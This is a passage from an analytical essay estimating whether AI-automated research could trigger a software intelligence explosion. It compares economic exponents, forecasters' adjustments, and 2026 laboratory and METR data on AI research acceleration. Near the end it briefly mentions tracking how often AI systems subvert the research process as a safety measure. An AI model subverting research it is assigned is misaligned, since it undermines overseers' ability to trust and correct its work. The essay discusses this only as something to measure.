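where T is the compute used for training and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant.

Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for the guesswork. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

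The table shows how the estimates change with the data and method, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ for compute | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
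| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The instrument in the last row is the general wage level for skilled work near each laboratory. It should affect the mix of inputs only through researchers' pay, so using it guards against the possibility that something else drives both pay and compute use.

The results for frontier-sized experiments are qualitatively similar in every case, as Whitfill and Wu say, but the results for compute are not. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89, which would limit the speed-up to about 30-fold if compute had two thirds of the weight. The estimate from 2020 onwards could easily be below 1 too.

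The estimate for frontier-sized experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments is the same in every laboratory and year, and once T is in the equation, only headcount is left to explain. They warn that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. They also argue that adding T should not have changed σ if the simpler version were correct, but this is weak evidence because of the same assumption.

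In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and leave open whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. The estimates show how much the conclusion depends on this relationship, but they cannot establish whether it holds.

### Getting more from the same chips

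Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If the numbers of experiments and automated researchers both grow in proportion to A, research input does too. The ceiling then disappears, whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for r returns to 1.

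Despite this reply, the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs still needs the Cobb-Douglas correction. Past software progress also reduced the compute each experiment needed, so the measured β already includes that benefit. Counting the resulting extra experiments as research input raises that input's past growth from 1.15 a year to 1.89 and lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. With these inputs, efficiency would have had to improve more than about 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1, which is three times the pace Ho considers most likely. The reply may apply better to the estimates based on papers. If the number of papers grew in line with the number of experiments, those estimates already count the extra experiments as input, and dividing them by three would be wrong.

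A sceptic can also reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. On constant hardware, a laboratory can run the same number of experiments that each use 1 per cent of its compute, however efficient its software becomes. Forethought responds that laboratories might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of their compute, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs. But for the ceiling to keep rising, these predictions would have to keep improving as software does. If each doubling of efficiency raises the number of useful experiments by only 41 per cent, and σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually determines the rate of progress, and r then has to exceed 2.

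Davidson also argues that training runs grew faster than the supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet software progress did not slow. This is less convincing for a single laboratory. A reader commenting on the discussion-forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, pointed out that a company that spends a hundred times more on each model can also spend a hundred times more on experiments. On You's figures, the research compute that OpenAI did not use for final training runs in 2024 could have supported 900 experiments, each using 1 per cent as much compute as all those runs together. Near-frontier experiments may therefore never have been scarce enough to test whether scarcity slows software progress.

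Another commenter noted that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour had grown by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but that share did not shrink. Davidson found this a compelling argument against a low σ when the input is compute, but a weaker one when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which changed much less.

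Researchers could also choose their experiments better. Davidson expects large numbers of automated researchers to have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Some improvements, such as better software for connecting a model to tools, need few large experiments. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has described how researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and run larger experiments only on those that still look promising. Better judgement at the early stages would leave more compute for the ideas most likely to work.

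Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that training efficiency could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He says that the choice of σ between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but his own formula shows a substantial difference earlier. With equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour speeds up progress 32-fold if σ is 1, but only 10-fold if σ is 0.83.

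### Which advances needed large amounts of compute?

How much researchers can learn from small experiments depends on the kind of invention they are looking for. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an invention compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with large amounts of compute. From published results, they estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts designs by a factor of 7 to 11. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent inventions they examined each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

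They then trained two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Two of the changes they tested alter attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others. Sparse attention considers only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing intermediate results. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings represent word order. FlashAttention does the usual attention calculation in a way that suits the chip's memory. In the table, a value of 2 means the changed model needed half as much compute.

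| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The attention changes hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one, so a researcher with only the smaller model would have rejected them. The figure of 0.96 is probably too low, because sparse attention gave the larger model a lower loss than the unchanged version (3.418 against 3.542), which should score above 1 by the study's definition.

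The combined benefit of the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these changes would help little at the frontier. But Sanderson and colleagues stopped training early and tested only two sizes, so the trend is very uncertain.

Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, argues that the results make a software intelligence explosion less likely. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), he writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain to compute-dependent inventions. Their share is between 85 and 90 per cent, based on the study's estimates, when gains are counted in doublings, which is what matters for r.

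But Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers often find compute-dependent inventions, which help most at large scale, in smaller experiments. Their estimate for the transformer comes from a translation model trained with 3.3×10^18 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses today. Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold advantage at a much smaller scale still. A laboratory with today's chips could test thousands of ideas at the scale where the transformer was first shown to work.

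In his answer to Davidson, Josephson partly concedes this. He thinks leading laboratories can identify compute-dependent inventions in medium-sized experiments, without constantly training frontier-sized models. But these experiments use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers have. That requirement supports his view that laboratories with more compute have an advantage, though it is weaker evidence that a frontier laboratory would run out of discoveries if its compute stopped growing.

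### If training compute stops growing

Constant hardware would also limit the size of the final training run, and so the value of scale-dependent improvements. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The usual one is C = A × T, in which better algorithms always help. The other is an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T

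in which they help only until A reaches T. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000, but doubling A again adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. Automated researchers could make a great leap in algorithms and be unable to use most of it.

Estimates of past progress include some gains that would not have occurred with constant compute. If the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues hold at large scales, the transformer's advantage over older designs grows about 70-fold, or six doublings, between the first transformer's 3.3×10^18 operations and the 2×10^23 in their extrapolation, without any new invention. Chan and colleagues say that such gains bias estimates of r upwards for a period when compute is constant or grows slowly. With constant compute, a laboratory could still enlarge its final training runs by taking compute from experiments.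 On You's figures, OpenAI could have made its final runs about ten times larger in 2024, but it could have done this only once and would have had no compute left for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise another possible explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found mostly scale-dependent improvements because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stayed constant, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the existing scale. Past data provide little evidence about how many such methods remain to be found, because they come from years in which training runs kept growing.

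## Do the estimates carry over to research done by AI?

The records of chess engines, solvers and AI subfields all describe research done by people. Forecasters who apply them to automated research have to make two further assumptions: that the exponents λ and β are the same for AI researchers as they were for people, and that a given improvement in AI systems is equivalent to a particular number of additional researchers.

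### How forecasters use the human record

The economic model *GATE* uses an r of 1.25 for software and changes the historical estimates least, though it slows progress as efficiency nears an assumed maximum. Its research input is money, so AI speeds up software research by making the economy richer, which leaves more to invest. The stock of chips grows at the same time. GATE's r of 1.25 is therefore not a forecast of a software intelligence explosion.

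Measuring research input in money instead of people can change the exponents a lot. For research on chips, GATE takes a λ of about 0.4 from Stockfish and multiplies it by 0.35, its figure for how strongly research labour responds to extra spending, to get a λ of 0.14.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 article for Forethought starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. As a rough check, they compare it with algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of around 4. Most programmers never try to improve an algorithm, so this check is weak, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge.

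They then argue that the vision estimate leaves out post-training and methods that make models run faster. These multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of 2. Gains in capability might raise it by another factor of 2. This gives a guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would stop growing. The starting value comes from data, but the two increases and the final reduction are judgements.

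Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out similar adjustments one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 | Estimate from one average growth rate |
| Better training also produces abler models | 2.8 | Judgement, guided by small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 | Judgement |
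| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured halving times |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over research | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

Only the starting value is an estimate of r. The first adjustment doubles it, a compromise between factors of 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The reduction in r from 3 to 1.7 is based on measurements, but interpreting them requires judgement. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap between the two halving times for image recognition, 9 and 16 months, to the growing scale of hardware, and multiply r by 9/16. But the gap may also come from the studies' different accuracy targets or from the wide uncertainty around the 9-month figure.

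The adjustments largely cancel out. Without the two increases, the estimate would be about 0.4, and without the three reductions it would be 4. Davidson and Houlden's final range, 0.4 to 3.6, is almost as wide.

The reduction for experimental compute looks too small for their own model, which gives compute half the weight in research. If experimental compute had grown as fast as labour, the model would imply halving r, to a final value of about 0.8. They cut it by only a quarter, partly because the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs has not risen. Their 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate follows directly from the range they chose for r, because they spread probability evenly over its logarithm and 58 per cent of the range on that scale lies above 1.

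### How much turns on the exponents?

The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues forecast follows from Ho and Whitfill's average exponents. With AI doing all the research on constant hardware,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1.40 − 1.01) = A^0.39.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings. They take 4.5 months for the first, from the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), and add up the series:

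4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks. In the equation, efficiency reaches infinity about two months later, so the forecast is reliable only if software is still far from its limits at that point.

The table repeats the calculation with other exponents. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and r stays constant. "Pace" is the growth rate relative to its starting value. Davidson and Houlden's λ already includes their weight for compute.

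| Source of the exponents | λ | β | r | Pace after 12 months | Pace after 17 months | Gain in efficiency after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 10 | 370-fold |
| GATE | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 18-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden, median | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 16-fold |
| Any equal exponents | – | – | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14-fold |
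| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 12-fold |
| Forethought's slow example | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7-fold |

Over 17 months, whether r is above or below 1 makes little difference. GATE's exponents and the Stockfish exponents give values of r on opposite sides of 1, yet they produce gains of 18-fold and 12-fold, respectively. The exponents of Chan and colleagues give an r only slightly higher than GATE's but a gain 20 times as large, because the gap between λ and β is 0.39 instead of 0.08. The larger gap depends on an implausibly high λ of 1.40.

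The threshold matters more over longer periods. After just over six years, the pace would have risen to ten times its starting level with GATE's exponents and fallen to half with Stockfish's.

The starting pace matters too, since every period in the calculation is proportional to the first doubling time. If efficiency were improving threefold a year at the start, the first doubling would take 7.6 months, and the tenfold acceleration would take 29 months. Forethought assumes that automation itself shortens the first doubling to one month. On that assumption, progress can be very fast for a year even if r is below 1, which rules out sustained acceleration. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months, compared with sevenfold in the accelerating forecast of Chan and colleagues.

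### Workforces far outside the record

Automation might suddenly increase a company's research workforce from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. Chan and colleagues base this figure on an estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. If that equals a day's work by one researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty.

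Nothing in the historical data resembles this increase. If the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast with a λ of 1.40, but only 15 times as fast with the Stockfish λ. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their calculation at the current pace. Economists have checked the law only against growth of a few per cent a year. Research input grew much faster in computer vision, but a single average growth rate is not enough to test whether the law holds at such speeds.

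The law also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Chan and colleagues cite Phil Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) on this concern, and note that some problems have to be solved in sequence. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and colleagues could share 95 days of the work but not the other five. With 400 researchers, it would take 5.2 days, a 19-fold speed-up. A Jones law with a λ of 0.5 predicts nearly the same speed-up, 20-fold. With 40,000 researchers, the law predicts a 200-fold speed-up, but the project would still take about five days. Once research reaches such a limit, adding researchers no longer raises the growth rate, and a positive β makes that rate fall.

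AI could ease this limit by thinking faster, since that would also shorten the five days. Davidson and Houlden therefore treat speed and numbers separately. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. With a λ of 0.6 and half the weight on compute, the additional researchers make progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, and faster thinking multiplies that by 30^0.5 = 5.5, so progress is about 15 times as fast overall. If the entire 900-fold increase (30 × 30) came from numbers, progress would be only 7.7 times as fast.

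Other methods give a wide range of estimates. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, that average implies that software progress would become ten times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. With their median estimates, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last, so the initial speed-up matters far more than r in the early stages.

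The value of λ estimated from human research may not apply to AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies of a model could share their internal states directly instead of describing them in words. That might reduce duplicated work and raise λ. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would lower it. We can't tell from data on human teams which effect would be larger.

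### More copies or abler researchers?

The Jones law implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same problem arises when forecasters count copies of an AI system as researchers.

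Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of work on one cannot make up for too little on another. The model holds the numbers of human researchers and chips constant.

If only efficiency improves, AI does ever more work on the tasks it can already perform, and people become the bottleneck on the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and the total workforce stops growing. Sustained acceleration therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1:

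efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

capability returns = g_H / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research input, g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_H is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, determines how much the remaining human tasks slow research overall. In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two returns.

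The efficiency returns are the familiar growth-rate ratio of 1.07. To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Since 2023 this time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. From the times that skilled people took on METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The corresponding exponent is 1.31, so

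g_H = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16.

With a σ of 0.61, the capability returns are 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5.

Tadepalli varies all the inputs in 200,000 simulations. In 56 per cent of them, the efficiency returns exceed 1. The capability returns do so in 85 per cent, and both do in 49 per cent, though he warns that this last figure is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. These results suggest that the supply of AI labour is more likely to prevent an explosion than AI's ability to take on new research tasks.

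However, the evidence for high capability returns is thin. The exponent of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, and Tadepalli takes his value from GATE. If σ were zero, meaning that the tasks could not replace each other at all, the capability returns would also be about 1.4 with the original exponent. With both the lower exponent and a σ of zero, they would be about 0.5.

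The model also removes only part of the original problem, because Tadepalli still treats better work within a single task as equivalent to cheaper work. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, that would appear in the model as higher efficiency. The model assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so he considers it unsuitable for research that AI has fully automated.

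Cunningham and colleagues look at how much AI already helps with research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the first coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. The evidence is rough, but it comes from AI systems that take part in research, whereas the historical estimates of r come almost entirely from human work.

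### Waiting for experiments and training runs

Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that takes a week. If the five days of sequential work in the earlier example were spent waiting for one experiment, AI researchers could finish sooner only by designing a shorter experiment or speeding up the software that runs it.

Training a model is the longest wait. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, every doubling after the second takes less than three months, the length of some large training runs today. The third to ninth doublings together take 9.4 months, enough time for about three such runs. Ord's proof concerns whether such delays rule out infinite growth at a finite date, but the delays can slow progress long before then.

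Suppose a laboratory replaces its automated researchers only once every three months, each time with a model that includes every improvement found so far, and the workforce stays constant between replacements. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, efficiency would be 18 times its initial level after 18 months, compared with almost 2,000 times if every improvement took effect immediately. The tenfold faster pace would arrive after a little over three years instead of 17 months. Even this slower estimate is optimistic, because a real model cannot include improvements that researchers discover while it is training.

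Laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. A laboratory could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable.

Davidson and Houlden model retraining by assuming that whenever the pace of progress doubles, the laboratory uses one additional doubling of efficiency to halve the training time. This hardly changes their estimated chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year, which is 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without. The same assumption, applied to the exponents of Chan and colleagues, delays the tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 23. But by then a three-month training run would have to take nine days, and each new model would still have to be good enough to justify replacing the last.

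### Reasons r could be higher

Most estimates of r leave out post-training, which is why Davidson and Houlden raise theirs by 45 per cent. Their adjustment counts the progress from post-training but not the research effort behind it. Suppose pretraining efficiency grows at 1.0 a year and research input at 0.7, which gives an r of 1.4. If post-training adds 0.45 to efficiency growth and nothing to input growth, r rises to 2.1. But if including post-training researchers raises input growth to 1.0, r stays at about 1.4. Post-training was a small field until recently and has expanded quickly, so the second case is at least as plausible.

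The value of exceptional ability is a better reason to think that human data understate the feedback from automated research. A few outstanding researchers may account for much of a field's progress. A laboratory cannot hire more of them at will, but it could run many copies of an AI system that matched them. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which Davidson and Houlden cite, puts the speed-up at 5-fold for AI that equals the best human programmers and 417-fold for AI that surpasses the best human researchers. Both figures are forecasters' judgements, but they illustrate how much can depend on ability alone.

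Estimates based on author counts cannot capture this effect, because the range of human ability hardly changed during the years they cover. If each doubling of training efficiency produced a model that could do the work of four times as many researchers, instead of twice as many, an r of 0.5 would be enough to keep progress from slowing. The factor of 2 that Davidson and Houlden use for capability assumes this fourfold gain, but the experiments and productivity studies it is based on did not measure how well AI systems do research.

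## What would measure the returns directly?

During 2026, the leading laboratories began publishing figures on the research that AI does for them. Unlike chess records and counts of papers, these figures concern the work that would drive a software intelligence explosion. They could eventually replace the proxies, but most so far describe how people and AI divide the work, not how fast research input and efficiency have grown.

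### What the laboratories report

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It reports that AI-written code rose to over 80 per cent of the total, and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Chan and colleagues cite the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent by August.

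OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the running time of coding agents, which write and run programs on their own. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the pace of overall progress to increase less than these measures.

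*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure that AI generated half of the company's new code by early 2026. The paper also reports that Google says it uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all of its coding, technical design and work on research ideas. Neither statement shows whether Google's research has become faster.

### Why a share of the work does not give r

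The share of a laboratory's code written by AI can rise from 1 to 80 per cent without any change in the pace of research, if typing code took little of its researchers' time or if they now spend that time checking the AI's work. The share also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so once AI writes all the code, a further tenfold rise in research effort would not change the figure.

The amount of code is closer to a research input, but writing code is only one part of the job. Suppose research output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with two inputs, code and everything else, and only code increases. Eight times as much code then raises output 2.8-fold if code has half the weight, but only 1.5-fold if it has a fifth. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's figure and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.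 He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Work that a company had put off for years is probably worth less per line than the work it chose to do first. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so some of the extra code has to wait.

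Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI avoids counting code, but people judge this badly. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

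Even a correct figure for personal productivity doesn't show how much faster AI improves. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputes an Anthropic estimate that staff would need roughly ten times the observed gain, or about a 40-fold speed-up, to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and interprets a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project as implying about eightfold. If progress rises as a power of researchers' speed, the three figures correspond to exponents of 0.19, 0.43 and 0.33. These exponents play a similar role to λ, but they describe all AI progress, including gains from larger training runs.

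### An outside measurement of acceleration

The closest thing to a direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on it. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, reviewed figures on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other laboratories' models. They are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and they tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

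Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. His main formula, which comes from Redwood Research's article, makes software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour alone caused the doubling, effective labour must have risen 3.5-fold. If compute rose by the same factor as labour, each needed only to double, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the acceleration. Some of labour's share would come from hiring rather than AI. The same doubling therefore fits very different estimates of what AI contributed, and only Anthropic's figures for research compute could show which is right.

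With good data on inputs, an acceleration would be more informative than steady growth, because it could separate λ from β. Suppose efficiency and research input had both been tripling every year, so that r was 1 and β equalled λ. Over the next year, the growth rate of efficiency doubles smoothly, from 1.1 to 2.2 in natural logarithms, and efficiency rises by a factor of e^1.65, or 5.2. Under the Jones law, the change in the growth rate must satisfy

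ln 2 = λ × (growth of research input) − β × 1.65.

If research input rose tenfold that year, its logarithm grew by 2.30, and λ is 0.69 / (2.30 − 1.65), or about 1.1. If input rose 20-fold, λ is about 0.5. These numbers are invented, and METR measured capability rather than efficiency, but the example shows why a yearly series for research input would be more useful now than when growth was steady.

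### The data that would fix each parameter

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that they would like laboratories to release. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The table sets out the main requests, along with what each would leave unknown.

| Requested data | What it would fix | What would remain unknown |
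|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Growth of efficiency, the numerator of r | How much came from better data or from distillation |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth of labour and its share of spending | The value of ideas from outside |
| Spending on experimental compute, by year and research area | Growth of experimental compute and its share | Whether useful experiments must grow with training runs |
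| Spending on running models for research | Growth of AI labour and its share | How much better an abler model's work is |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of research input, the denominator of r | Which input mattered most |
| Randomised trials with models of different capability | Response of research effort to capability | Whether gains on short tasks add up to progress |
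| Newer comparisons between a better model and more copies of a weaker one | Value of capability relative to numbers | Whether the value is the same in research |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | Response of capability to efficiency | What happens beyond the largest scale tested |
| Spending on training data | Growth of data as an input to capability | How much capability each purchase added |

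They also want to know how AI systems perform on real problems in training language models, and what a lab gets for its money from AI agents, from people, or from a mix of the two.

The request about running models is important because one of the two ways to estimate how much AI raises research effort depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With r at 1, the threshold they give is therefore a 15 per cent (1/6.5) increase in research effort per point. They suggest two ways to find the actual increase. The first uses reports of engineers' productivity, which give about 9 per cent per point. The second multiplies the value of a point by the share of research spending that goes on running models. Older studies imply that one point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more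 copies of a model. For the second method to also give 9 per cent, running models would have to take between 30 and 60 per cent of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low.

OpenAI's usage figures suggest how large that share might be. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using over $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using over $7,000 each. The average must then be at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days. If OpenAI's research organisation had 3,000 members, the minimum would be $0.7 billion a year, a small fraction of the company's roughly $50 billion compute commitment for 2026. Much of that compute serves customers, and a few very heavy users could raise the average well above the minimum. Even so, a share of 30 per cent seems implausible. Either the reported productivity gains are too high,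 or a more capable AI model is worth far more than the older studies imply. METR calls the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

### Who would collect the data

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI's role in research and suggested who should track them. Three relate directly to the growth of research input: the number of researchers, how a company allocates its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. They consider these relatively easy for companies to track. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work, and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI would take much more. Other measures, such as how often AI systems subvert the research process and how well people catch their mistakes, matter for safety oversight but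 would not help to estimate r.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting commercially sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies but hide the differences between laboratories that analysts need to separate λ from β. A government could avoid this problem by having its own analysts work with each company's figures and publish only the resulting estimates.

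Chan and colleagues later went further and urged policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to both governments and independent auditors. They argue that much of the evidence exists only inside the companies, since laboratories use their best systems internally first. Existing reporting rules either do not properly cover that use or do not specify which indicators to report, and companies' voluntary disclosures are incomplete and uneven. They want companies to report, among other things, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, because estimates of r depend on that split. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

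OpenAI also supports a legal requirement to track progress towards self-improving AI publicly, though it wants to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that these confidential details might help competitors make faster progress. That is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide the growth rate of a research budget, from which a competitor could learn little about how to build a better model.

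Giving outsiders access to the data can change the conclusions even when the data stay private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Experiments with compute and labour

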